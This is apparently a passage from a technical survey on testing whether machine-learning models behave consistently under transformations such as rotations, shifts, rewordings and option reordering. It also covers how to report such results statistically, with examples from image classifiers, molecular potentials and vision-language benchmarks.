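| Dataset | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, quarter turns only | 86.9% |
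| QM7b | Small molecules | 89.7% |
| ModelNet40 | Digital models of everyday objects | 93.9% |
| QM9 | Small molecules | 98.3% |

In all four datasets, certain orientations are much more common than others. The test also works for other transformations. In a collection of crystals described as text, a network could tell the original order of the atoms from a shuffled one 95% of the time.

If rotating an image leaves traces such as blur or empty corners, a network may score highly by learning to recognize those traces instead of orientation. The results above avoid this problem because quarter turns of digits need no interpolation, and neither do rotations of molecules or point clouds, which consist of coordinates.

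Lawrence and colleagues then trained classifiers with and without random rotations and tested them on both kinds of data.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, rotated test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| MNIST, rotated | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40, original | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| ModelNet40, rotated | 62.0% | 62.4% |

For ModelNet40, training on rotated objects lowers the score on the original test set by 16 points and raises it on the rotated one by more than 45. A program that only receives aligned objects should use the classifier trained without rotation, since its failures on rotated objects won't matter there. A robot that has to recognize a chair lying on its side needs the classifier trained with rotation.

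The drop in performance on ModelNet40 probably occurs because an object's orientation carries information about its class. A simple predictor that used only orientation identified the class 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the molecules, orientation carried almost no information about the properties to be predicted. Training on rotated copies reduced the error on the original test sets for four of the five properties in the main comparison, even though some orientations were much more common than others. One possible reason is that small groups of atoms within a molecule are less consistently aligned than the whole molecule. For such groups in QM9, the score was only 65.9%.

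The score describes the dataset, so evaluators can't use it to decide whether a changed answer matters. In QM9, the orientations probably come from the default settings of the software that generated the structures. A molecule has no right way up, so a predicted energy that changes with rotation is wrong, however rarely the dataset contains that rotation. With photographs, the preferred orientation may come from photographers' habits, which don't apply to a camera on a robot or a car. Evaluators can still learn from the score that ordinary test accuracy reveals little about other orientations, and that an average over all rotations gives much weight to inputs the dataset rarely contains.

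Urbano and Romero (2023), in *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries*, estimate the usual range of orientations separately for each input. Their program finds the images most similar to the input when orientation is ignored, then measures how far each is turned from a common central position. If the angles are spread evenly up to some limit, that limit is about twice their average size. They tested the method on images of digits, rotating 0 to 4 by up to 60° and 5 to 9 by up to 90°. The method can flag an input whose orientation is outside its usual range. But an orientation outside that range does not necessarily change the label, since a lemon is still a lemon when photographed from a new angle.

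### Ignoring a change that matters

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define this failure with a classifier D and an "oracle" o, such as a person, who gives the true label. Two inputs x and x* reveal excessive invariance if

D(x) = D(x*) but o(x) ≠ o(x*).

To find images that look different but get identical predictions, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backward. It outputs one score for each class and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate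 as standard networks of the time, and a similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet152. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to label its training data.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that making a model less sensitive can make it more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that shifting the same 3 slightly to one side changes 100 pixels. A model that ignores every change of up to 20 pixels will call the 5 a 3. A model that ignores only smaller changes may still misclassify the shifted 3. No limit on the number of changed pixels guarantees the right answer in both cases, because that number does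 not reflect whether people see a different digit. Tests based on shifts and rotations partly avoid this problem because they define the permitted changes by kind instead of size.

They tested the argument on MNIST by editing digits and asking 40 people to label them. For 55 of 100 images, an automatic method produced an edit that led at least 70% of the labelers to agree on a new digit. These successful edits changed about 26 pixels on average. On edited images with a new human label, an ordinary network's output matched that label 80% of the time, while the output of a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched it only 38% of the time. Jacobsen (2019) had earlier reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

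Another network had a mathematical proof that it would keep the right label on 87% of test images if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images edited within this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labelers' answers only 63%. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit.

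These edits were deliberate, so the figures do not measure how often excessive invariance causes errors in ordinary use. But they show that a low flip rate can be a fault, as with the untrained networks that looked invariant because they barely responded to their input. A test can detect this fault only if it includes some changes that should alter the answer.

### Choosing which transformations to test

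Suppose an evaluator wants to test a program that reads handwritten digits from photographs of forms. The choice of transformations can follow six steps:

1. **List the changes that occur in use.** People hold their phones at a slight angle and sometimes photograph a form upside down. They do not produce mirror images, so the test can leave those out.
2. **Decide what the right answer becomes.** If the program has to read upside-down forms, a turned 6 is still a 6. If another program has already turned the page upright, half turns do not belong in the test.
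3. **Set the range for each kind of input.** A few people label a sample of transformed digits without seeing the originals. Where they no longer agree on the intended digit, the evaluator narrows the range for that digit or, if the writing itself has changed, corrects the label.
4. **Check the procedure.** The evaluator rotates the photograph of the whole form before cutting out the digit, which avoids empty corners, and turns some images back again to see whether blur alone changes the answer.
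5. **Compare the transformed images with real ones.** If a small network can easily tell them apart, the evaluator finds out whether the cause is an artefact or an unusual orientation, and reports results for common and rare orientations separately.
6. **Include changes that should alter the answer.** Adding a short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and the program's answer should change with it.

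## When is an average good enough?

Once an evaluator has chosen realistic transformations and decided the correct answers for the transformed inputs, there is a strong argument for looking only at the average loss over the transformed test set, regardless of how the model behaves within each orbit.

### The case for averages

Let p(x, g) be the share of cases in which a user will meet input x in version g, and let ℓ(x, g) be the cost of the model's answer to it. The expected cost per answer is

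Σ_x Σ_g p(x, g) ℓ(x, g),

and n answers cost n times as much on average. The sum is the same whether the costs fall on a few inputs in every version or on every input in a few versions. Models A and B in the earlier ten-input table are both right 80% of the time, so they would cost this user the same, although only A is invariant.

On this view, invariance is valuable only for the errors it prevents. For squared error, the average loss over an orbit already includes the spread of the outputs, so an evaluator who added a penalty for inconsistency would count the same errors twice. Shen and colleagues suggest using whichever model has the lower loss on held-out data. Networks with built-in equivariance to 3D rotations can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because their code is less optimized, so an ordinary network may reach a lower loss with the same computing time.

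Averages can also be adequate for judging overall ability. Faghih and colleagues consider accuracy on the original wording a sound proxy for comparing models in aggregate, even though they found instability under paraphrasing.

### What the argument assumes

For an average to be good enough, each kind of input has to be as frequent in the test as it is in use. Suppose one detector finds 96% of objects in most of the picture but only 40% in a strip along the left edge that covers 5% of positions, while another finds 90% everywhere. If objects are equally likely to appear at any position, the first detector is better, finding 93.2% on average. But with a fixed camera beside a warehouse door, every parcel may appear at the left edge, where the second detector is better. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting the average by where parcels appear in front of this camera, which requires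 a score for each position.

An average also has to count each error in proportion to the harm it does. Accuracy counts every error as 1, but missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk may do no harm, while missing the same pedestrian in the car's lane could be fatal. Weights can solve this problem too, if someone can quantify the harm.

No weighted average is enough when the consequences depend on several answers together. Suppose the ten inputs in the table are people and the five versions are photographs that a door camera takes on different days. Model A rejects the same two people every time, while Model B rejects each of the ten people once in five attempts. Both models reject ten photographs, but trying again helps only the people Model B rejects. If the door opened only after five correct recognitions in a row, Model B would let nobody in and Model A would still admit eight people.

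### Molecular models that learn rotations

If a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms should turn with it. Shen and colleagues trained three networks whose design does not guarantee this, and measured how much of their squared error on held-out data came from inconsistency across rotations. That share fell to 2% or less in all three networks within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

For two of the networks, this low point came early and the share then rose. Shen and colleagues report that the share for VoxMol, which removes noise from 3D grids of atomic densities, fell from about 80% to 2% and was back up to 5 to 10% after 50,000 steps. It rose because the rest of the error kept falling while the spread leveled off, not because the network became less equivariant. The share for Proteína, which turns noise into protein structures, finished between 0.04% and about 6%, depending on how much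 noise remained in the input. The share for EScAIP, which predicts forces, finished at 0.006%.

Domina and colleagues report figures that look much larger. They trained PET, a transformer without built-in rotational equivariance, to predict the energy, forces and stress of atomic structures. For each structure, they divided the standard deviation of the output over orientations by the model's absolute error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. Most of the discrepancy arises because Shen and colleagues use squared errors. Squaring the three ratios gives roughly 1%, 10% and 7%. Conversely, a 2% share of squared error means a typical spread of about 14% of the typical error.

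Rotations may be unusually easy to learn. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a model would need to learn each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter). Their estimates are about 20,000 copies for rotations, a million for shifts within a box 10 Å wide, and 30!, or about 10³², for the order in which a program lists 30 neighboring atoms. Small training sets are another exception. When Shen and colleagues trained EScAIP on only 500 or 5,000 examples, its equivariance error kept growing as training continued.

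An experiment by Domina and colleagues shows why average loss should be checked first. They trained PET to predict a finely varying component of the electron density around atoms. Over 2,000 passes through the data, its equivariance error fell, but its prediction error stayed the same. PET had learned to output values near zero for every molecule, which lowered its equivariance error because zero is the same in every orientation. It learned the task only after the researchers gave it a more detailed description of the angles between atoms.

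### Small violations that change a result

In a molecular simulation, the predicted forces determine where the atoms move next, so each prediction affects the next input. Even a tiny error can accumulate if it always points the same way. Over a million steps, a constant error adds up to a million times its size, while errors of the same size but random sign typically add up to only about a thousand times that size.

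Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for effects of imperfect equivariance in a PET model they had trained on 1,593 configurations of liquid water. In a simulation of 512 molecules, they found no measurable effect on the liquid's structure or on how fast its molecules moved and turned. Ice was a harder test, because the energies of different arrangements of its molecules differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. The error from imperfect equivariance was about 0.02 meV.

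The angular momentum of a single molecule in empty space, however, slowly changed direction, though it should stay constant because nothing acts on the molecule from outside. The model had never seen an isolated molecule in training, so this case also breaks the condition that test inputs match those in use. Averaging the predictions over 36 rotations and inversions greatly slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Langer and colleagues also suggest rotating the whole system at random before each prediction. This turns an error with a fixed direction into noise, which a simulation can tolerate, and adds almost no computation. They warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare cases with absurd results.

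Bigi and colleagues found a more dramatic change in titanium. At high temperature, titanium atoms form a body-centered cubic crystal. In calculations that leave out temperature, this structure is unstable because the forces cancel exactly but any small push makes it collapse. An exactly equivariant model provides no push. In a large PET model, a slight directional error in the predicted stress sent the crystal toward a face-centered cubic structure. Averaging over rotations only delayed the collapse, but removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

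Bigi and colleagues let 256,963 crystal structures settle into nearby low-energy positions and checked how many kept their original symmetry. They regard changes in symmetry as mostly benign, since the model moves away from a structure that was unstable anyway. These changes can still disrupt automated workflows that classify crystals by symmetry.

| Tolerance for judging symmetry | Forces derived from the energy | Forces predicted directly |
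|---|---|---|
| 0.01 Å | 70% | 16% |
| 0.1 Å | 88% | 81% |

With directly predicted forces, averaging over rotations and inversions raised the figure from 16% to 77%. Some losses of symmetry may be correct, because some starting structures may have been unstable, like the titanium crystal.

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 such potentials, all with very small reported errors. Their 14 tests need no reference data because physics or mathematics determines the correct result. For example, rotating a structure must leave its energy unchanged. Each test converts a deviation d into a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ is a scale set for that test. The overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95.

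The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 14 scores and takes the 14th root, so one very low score pulls down the result. PET-OAM-XL, from the same family as the model in the titanium test, has an ordinary average of 0.75 but a geometric mean of 0.11, mainly because its score for rotation rounds to 0.000. For many uses, this is less serious than it sounds. The scale for symmetry tests is 0.001, so a deviation of 0.01 gives e⁻¹⁰, which also rounds to zero. On a benchmark for identifying stable crystals, Bigi and colleagues' PET model scored 0.924, against 0.925 for its best competitor.

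Relying on average error is riskier for simulations. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a model that was trained further on one material. Its errors against reference data shrank, but its physical consistency worsened until simulations with it failed. Selecting a version of the model by average error would therefore have meant choosing one that didn't work.

### Voting over transformed inputs

Two models with the same average are no longer equally useful if the user can make several versions of an input and combine the answers. In the ten-input table, a majority vote over the five versions raises Model B's accuracy to 100% and leaves Model A's at 80%. Model B, the less invariant model, is therefore the better choice for a user who can run the model five times per answer.

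Instability is a disadvantage for a weak model when its predictions are combined by majority vote. If a model gets two of five versions of every input right and gives the same wrong answer to the other three, its average accuracy is 40%. A vote over the five versions would be wrong on every input, so accuracy would fall to zero. An invariant model with 40% accuracy would still have 40% after the vote.

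Faghih and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On grade-school mathematics problems, which most of their 13 models usually solved, a vote that took the most common result across wordings was more accurate than the average wording for every model, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, the vote was less accurate than the average wording for 11 of the 13. The vote treats all wrong answers as one result, so a vote over the answers themselves might do better. Even on the mathematics problems, voting beat the original wording for only one model, so it mostly recovered accuracy lost through paraphrasing.

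They also tried self-paraphrasing, in which a model writes several paraphrases of a question and then gives one answer with all of them in view, so there is no vote. The table shows four of the seven models they tested on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2%, 12.3% | 39.5%, 68.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4%, 41.8% | 50.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9%, 18.4% | 25.5%, 18.9% |
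| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7%, 4.0% | 48.3%, 76.3% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But all six gave more wrong answers too, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 attempted 49% of the questions before self-paraphrasing and 81% after, and the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. If a wrong answer subtracts as much from a model's score as a correct one adds, self-paraphrasing made GPT-3.5 much worse and helped GPT-4o, the one model that gave fewer correct answers.

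Combining versions helped object detectors slightly. Manfredi and Wang ran each detector on the four one-pixel versions of every picture, moved the boxes back and merged them with non-maximum suppression. The main COCO score rose from 36.5 to 36.7 for RetinaNet, from 37.6 to 38.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 34.6 to 35.6 for CenterNet, but this took four times as much computation. These gains are between a fifth and three fifths of the best gains the greedy search found using labels. Unlike voting, merging can keep a box found in only one version, whether the box is right or wrong. CenterNet does not normally use non-maximum suppression, so part of its gain may come from that step alone.

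The clearest gains come from charts. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* uses a program that draws the same data in eight styles, with different plotting software, colors and fonts. The right answer is known exactly and is the same in every style, which avoids the problem of faulty paraphrases. The table compares the accuracy of a single answer, a vote over eight random answers to one drawing, and a vote over the eight drawings. For numerical answers, the median replaces the vote.

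| Model | One answer | Eight answers, one drawing | Eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Asking about the same drawing eight times hardly helped, so the gain came from changing the drawing. The choice of changes also matters. After subtracting background variation, switching the plotting software altered answers more than twice as often as the next most influential change. Most of the other changes had no detectable effect.

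### Errors shared by the whole orbit

If a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of an input, any rule that chooses among its answers will return that wrong answer, however many versions are used.

For numerical outputs, averaging removes the spread in Shen and colleagues' formula but not the error of the consensus. If the spread makes up 2% of the loss, averaging over every rotation can lower the loss by at most 2%. Models that have learned a symmetry well therefore gain the least from averaging over it. This fits Abbott and colleagues' finding that such averaging rarely improved molecular spectra.

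### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Even when a vote cannot correct an error, agreement may show which answers to trust. In the chart experiment, agreement is the share of the eight drawings that received the most common answer. Counting ties as half, a question the vote got right has higher agreement than one it got wrong in 86 to 91% of such pairs, depending on the model. For two of the three models, agreement was a better guide than the probability the model gave to its own words, and for the third it was about equally good.

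High agreement proves that an answer is right only if the model's wrong answers vary enough. Suppose no single wrong answer to a question makes up more than 1/L of the model's errors on it. Then no wrong answer can receive more than 1/L of the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If the errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and any answer with more than half of the votes is right. If the model always makes the same mistake, L is 1 and even a unanimous answer could be wrong.

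On the charts where the vote was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, so the most common wrong answer typically accounted for two thirds to three quarters of all errors. These are medians, so a threshold of 75% agreement would still let some wrong answers through. Small samples also exaggerate agreement. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will receive 64% of eight votes on average.

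Training a model to agree with itself can make its agreement useless as a sign of accuracy. In the same paper, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers to 250 chart questions, without using the correct answers. In five runs, its majority-vote accuracy fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on two other types, although its agreement on those two types rose in every run. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos had reported gains from a similar method on nine benchmarks, so the result probably depends on how often the majority answer is right before training. Where it was wrong, as on many scatter plots, training made the model repeat the wrong answer more consistently.

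## How should results be reported and models compared?

A response profile describes how one model behaves, but two profiles do not always show which model is better. Suppose detector A scores 0.90 on centered objects and 0.60 on objects at the edge of the picture, while detector B scores 0.84 and 0.78. If a share e of the objects is at the edge, their average scores are

A: 0.90 − 0.30e

B: 0.84 − 0.06e.

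A has the higher average only if fewer than a quarter of the objects are at the edge, so the choice again depends on where objects appear when the model is used.

If one detector's profile were higher at every position, that detector would score higher under any weighting. When the profiles cross, any single score implies a choice of weights, even an unintended one. A plain average over a test grid weights each position equally, so adding more edge positions to the grid would favor B even though neither detector had changed.

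Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe the same problem in benchmarks that combine many tasks. The language benchmark BIG-bench has over 200 tasks, and its overall score gives sports understanding as much weight as causal reasoning. They also cite a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong on 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A test set with only light-skinned faces would therefore have made it look much better.

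### The mean, the worst case and a percentile

An evaluator who doesn't know how often each version occurs can compare worst cases instead. B then scores higher, 0.78 to 0.60. But the result can depend on a version that almost never occurs.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure between the two. An input counts as correct if the model is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of its transformed versions, where ρ is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses:

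ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs x for which P[f(gx) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here y is the right answer and P is the probability over randomly drawn transformations g. With a finite list of versions and a tolerance of zero, this is strict accuracy.

Robey and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR10 classifiers, using random changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each color value. The table compares three ways of training, including adversarial training, which uses the most damaging changes a search can find, and their own method, which minimizes the average loss over the worst share ρ of random changes. This average is called conditional value at risk in finance.

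| Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robey and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 94.4% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Average over random changes | 91.3% | 84.2% | 93.8% |
| Right on at least 90% of changes | 86.4% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Right on at least 95% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Right on at least 99% | 79.2% | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| Most damaging change found | 1.3% | 47.1% | 0.7% |

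Each of the three methods scores best in at least one row. Standard training beats adversarial training at a tolerance of 5% but loses to it at 1%, so a small change in tolerance can reverse a ranking. The third method's success may not generalize. *PRBench* (2025), which compared a larger set of training methods, found that adversarial training usually did better than methods designed for this kind of measure, both on the measure itself and in the worst case.

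Robey and colleagues also use a simple problem to explain why a tolerance slightly above zero can differ so much from zero. Two classes form overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, and each input may move a fixed distance in any direction. The accuracy lost by demanding robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink at zero tolerance. With many dimensions, a random step rarely points in the one direction that leads across the boundary between the classes, but the worst step always does. We can infer little from this result about shifts and rotations, which have only a few dimensions, so harmful ones can make up a large share of the orbit.

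A percentile score has a practical advantage over strict accuracy: it settles at a fixed value as the evaluator draws more random transformations, while strict accuracy can keep falling. But the percentile score needs enough versions of each input. With 16 versions, one error is 6.25% of the total, so a tolerance of 5% allows no errors. The score can also jump when the tolerance changes slightly. In the earlier ten-input table, Model B gets four of five versions of every input right, so it scores 100% at a tolerance of 20% and 0% at any lower tolerance. Reporting the score at several tolerances, as in the table above, makes such jumps visible.

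### Requiring the right answer in every order

Some benchmarks already use strict accuracy for one simple transformation, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. *MMBench* (2023) introduced this rule for vision-language models, with 3,217 questions of two to four options each. A model answers a four-option question four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. If the right option starts under A, its letter becomes D, then C, then B, so the model has to change its letter (equivariance) to keep picking the same option (invariance).

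The rule removes most of the credit for guessing. A model that always answers "A" would get about 25% of four-option questions right in a single pass but none under the rule. The score of OpenFlamingo v2, an early model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, though the size of the drop varies widely between models.

| Model | One order | Every order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% |
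| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 77.7% | 68.2% |

InternLM-XComposer2 moves from third place to first, and Yi-VL-34B overtakes Qwen-VL-Plus.

Later benchmarks adopted the rule, including *AVTrustBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and video, and *MangaUB* (2024), which tests how well models understand Japanese comics. *MangaUB* has questions with up to seven options, and the rule gets stricter with each added option. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* therefore also reports a second score, which counts a question as correct if the model's most common answer is right.

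Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, ran models on eight benchmarks, which took more than ten billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Showing every question in k orders would have multiplied that number by k. They compared this procedure with using a single order and found broadly the same ranking, so they mostly used a single order. Faghih and colleagues cite a similar result for rewordings, which lowered scores but left rankings largely unchanged. A single order or wording therefore seems adequate for separating models whose scores are far apart, but a gap of one or two points may not hold if the order changes.

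The evaluator can save some runs by stopping at a model's first failure on a question, as *MMBench* recommends. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering correctly on each pass would need about three passes per four-option question instead of four. But stopping early leaves the response profile incomplete, so the evaluator can't tell how many of the four orders the model would have failed or compute its average over them.

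### Many versions of the same image

Testing 1,000 images with 16 shifts each gives 16,000 scores, but they contain much less information than scores on 16,000 different images. If a model recognizes a cup in one position, it will probably recognize it two pixels away. For n images with m versions each and a correlation c between scores on the same image, the equivalent number of independent images is

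nm / (1 + (m − 1)c).

With a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 16,000/13, or about 1,230. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1.1 points. Treating the 16,000 scores as independent would give 0.3 points. Using more shifts per image would barely reduce the standard error, because even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only to 1,250.

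Spreading a fixed number of runs over many images gives the most precise average. With 16,000 runs and the same correlation, 4,000 images with four shifts each give an average about as precise as 4,700 independent images would, while 16,000 images with one random shift each give the precision of the full 16,000. But an evaluator who wants to know where in the orbit a model fails needs many versions of each image.

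Such mistakes seem to be common. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

One remedy is to resample whole images. The evaluator draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each image together, then computes the score for the new set. The evaluator repeats this procedure, often 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Questions that share an image also have to stay together, as they did in Qiao and colleagues' test with shuffled visual tokens. The method works for average precision too, because the evaluator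 can recompute it for every resampled set.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Two models tested on the same images tend to fail on many of the same ones, and a paired test uses this overlap. Suppose two models are both right on 735 of 1,000 images and both wrong on 165. The first is right alone on 65 and the second on 35. Their accuracies are 80% and 77%, and only the 100 images on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If d is the share of such images and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

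√((d − Δ²)/n),

or 1.0 point here. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the first model is probably better. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images gives a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, which leaves the question open.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models with its own standard error. A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't replace these figures, because the error of a difference depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, which varies from pair to pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that such a leaderboard has to compress all the pairwise comparisons and so loses information.

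The lowest accuracy measured across several shifts tends to be below the model's true accuracy at that shift. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of 16 shifts, and an evaluator measures each on a different set of 100 images. Every measurement has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the 16 will be about 73% on average, so the evaluator would find a weak spot that doesn't exist. If the evaluator uses the same 100 images for all the shifts, the errors are correlated, and the bias is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8, the lowest score would average about 77%. To remove the bias, the evaluator can use half of the images to find the worst shift and the other half to measure the model's accuracy there.

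### Models that answer at random

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the transformation. Cha and colleagues measured this with prompts that listed the weights of a small network storing one of six kinds of shape. The model had to name the shape. The transformed prompt reordered and rescaled the network's neurons without changing the shape. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered the original and the transformed prompt three times each for 60 shapes, giving 720 responses in total.

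| | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy, transformed | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Two answers to the original differ | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| An answer to the original and one to the transformed prompt differ | 15.7% | 20.9% |

An evaluator who collects only one answer to each prompt might report a flip rate of about 16% for Astra, although most of those flips would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. In an earlier round with the weaker GPT-6 Luna, 25 of 60 answers changed after the transformation and 23 of 60 changed when the same prompt was repeated.

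Repeating only the original prompt and subtracting the disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between original and transformed answers can hide a change in the model's behavior. Suppose a model answers the original prompt with "circle" or "square" at random, with equal probability, and always answers the transformed prompt with "circle". Half of all pairs of repeats differ, and so do half of the pairs of original and transformed answers. The subtraction gives zero, even though the model went from answering at random to always giving the same answer.

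Repeating both prompts solves this problem. If D is the chance that two answers differ, the measure is

D(original, transformed) − ½[D(original, original) + D(transformed, transformed)].

It is zero only if the model gives each possible answer with the same probability in both cases. In the example, it is 0.5 − ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25. Cha and colleagues estimated it at 0.019 for Astra and 0.026 for Sol.

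They also prove that one answer per transformed prompt is not enough in general, even with unlimited repeats of the original prompt. With only one answer per prompt, a model that guesses at random on each transformed prompt looks the same as one that has a fixed answer to each, if the fixed answers vary randomly across prompts. But one answer per prompt is enough to estimate a change in accuracy, because the chance of a right answer can be averaged over prompts.

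The result remained uncertain even with 720 responses. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points for both models, with intervals that exclude zero (−12.8 to −2.2 for Astra and −12.8 to −1.7 for Sol). But a test of whether the answer probabilities had changed at all was inconclusive for both (p = 0.162). This test ignores which answer is right, and a shape provides no information if at least five of its six answers agree. Only 9 of the 60 shapes were informative for Astra and 13 for Sol. In a simulation based on another model's known probabilities, the test detected a real change only 11.5% of the time with three repeats per side, so its inconclusive result is not evidence that the models are invariant.

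Randomness also lowers strict accuracy. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try has only a 44% chance of answering it correctly 16 times in a row, even if the wording never changes. Before attributing low strict accuracy across 16 rewordings to the changes in wording, the evaluator should compute strict accuracy across 16 repeats of the original wording.

### Choosing the test in advance

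Evaluators have many legitimate choices of transformation, range and score, so they can easily find a combination that favors one model. The developer of detector A could test mainly centered objects, and the developer of B could report the worst case. Even choosing favorable one-pixel shifts can change a detector's AP by as much as the gap between two models. An evaluator with no preference can also find a difference by chance. If two models are equally good under 20 transformations, and the evaluator runs an independent test for each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

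The usual protection is to fix the choices before seeing any results. For the 720 responses, Cha and colleagues chose the prompts, the rule for including answers and the two main tests in advance, and they adjusted the results for running two tests. Burnell and colleagues give similar advice for breakdowns by type of input, because a small subset of the data can look unusual by chance.

Anyone claiming that a model is invariant has to choose how large a change still counts as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets these limits in advance and also checks that its method finds no difference between two samples from the same model. A small test rarely finds a significant change, so failing to find one isn't enough to show invariance. In Qiao and colleagues' shuffling test, for example, the interval for the change in accuracy reached about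 3.5 points in either direction. This supports the claim that accuracy changed by less than 4 points, but not that it changed by less than 1.

### Publishing the result for every input

If evaluators publish every score, readers can apply their own weights. A hospital or a warehouse could recompute a model's average for the conditions it expects without rerunning the model. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break down performance by relevant features, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and release the result for each input along with the information needed to analyze it. They cite an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

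For example, one AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Only a case-by-case comparison can reveal this pattern, which suggests that the system and the radiologists could usefully check each other's work.

Burnell and colleagues also discuss why researchers withhold results. Cleaning and documenting the data is work that brings little credit, and researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up analyses first.

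By 2026, the technical obstacles to releasing item-level results were smaller. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. OpenEval stores each original item separately from the input the model received. This suits invariance tests, which require linking each transformed input to its original.

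In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a common format for results from papers, leaderboards and testing software. Their collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but most published evaluations still don't come with data for each input. The researchers write that results are often reduced to a table of aggregate scores. Their format makes the file with individual answers optional, so a company's published scores can enter the collection without it.

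Details of the testing procedure can also change scores. Batzner and colleagues mention two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the exam benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the testing software.

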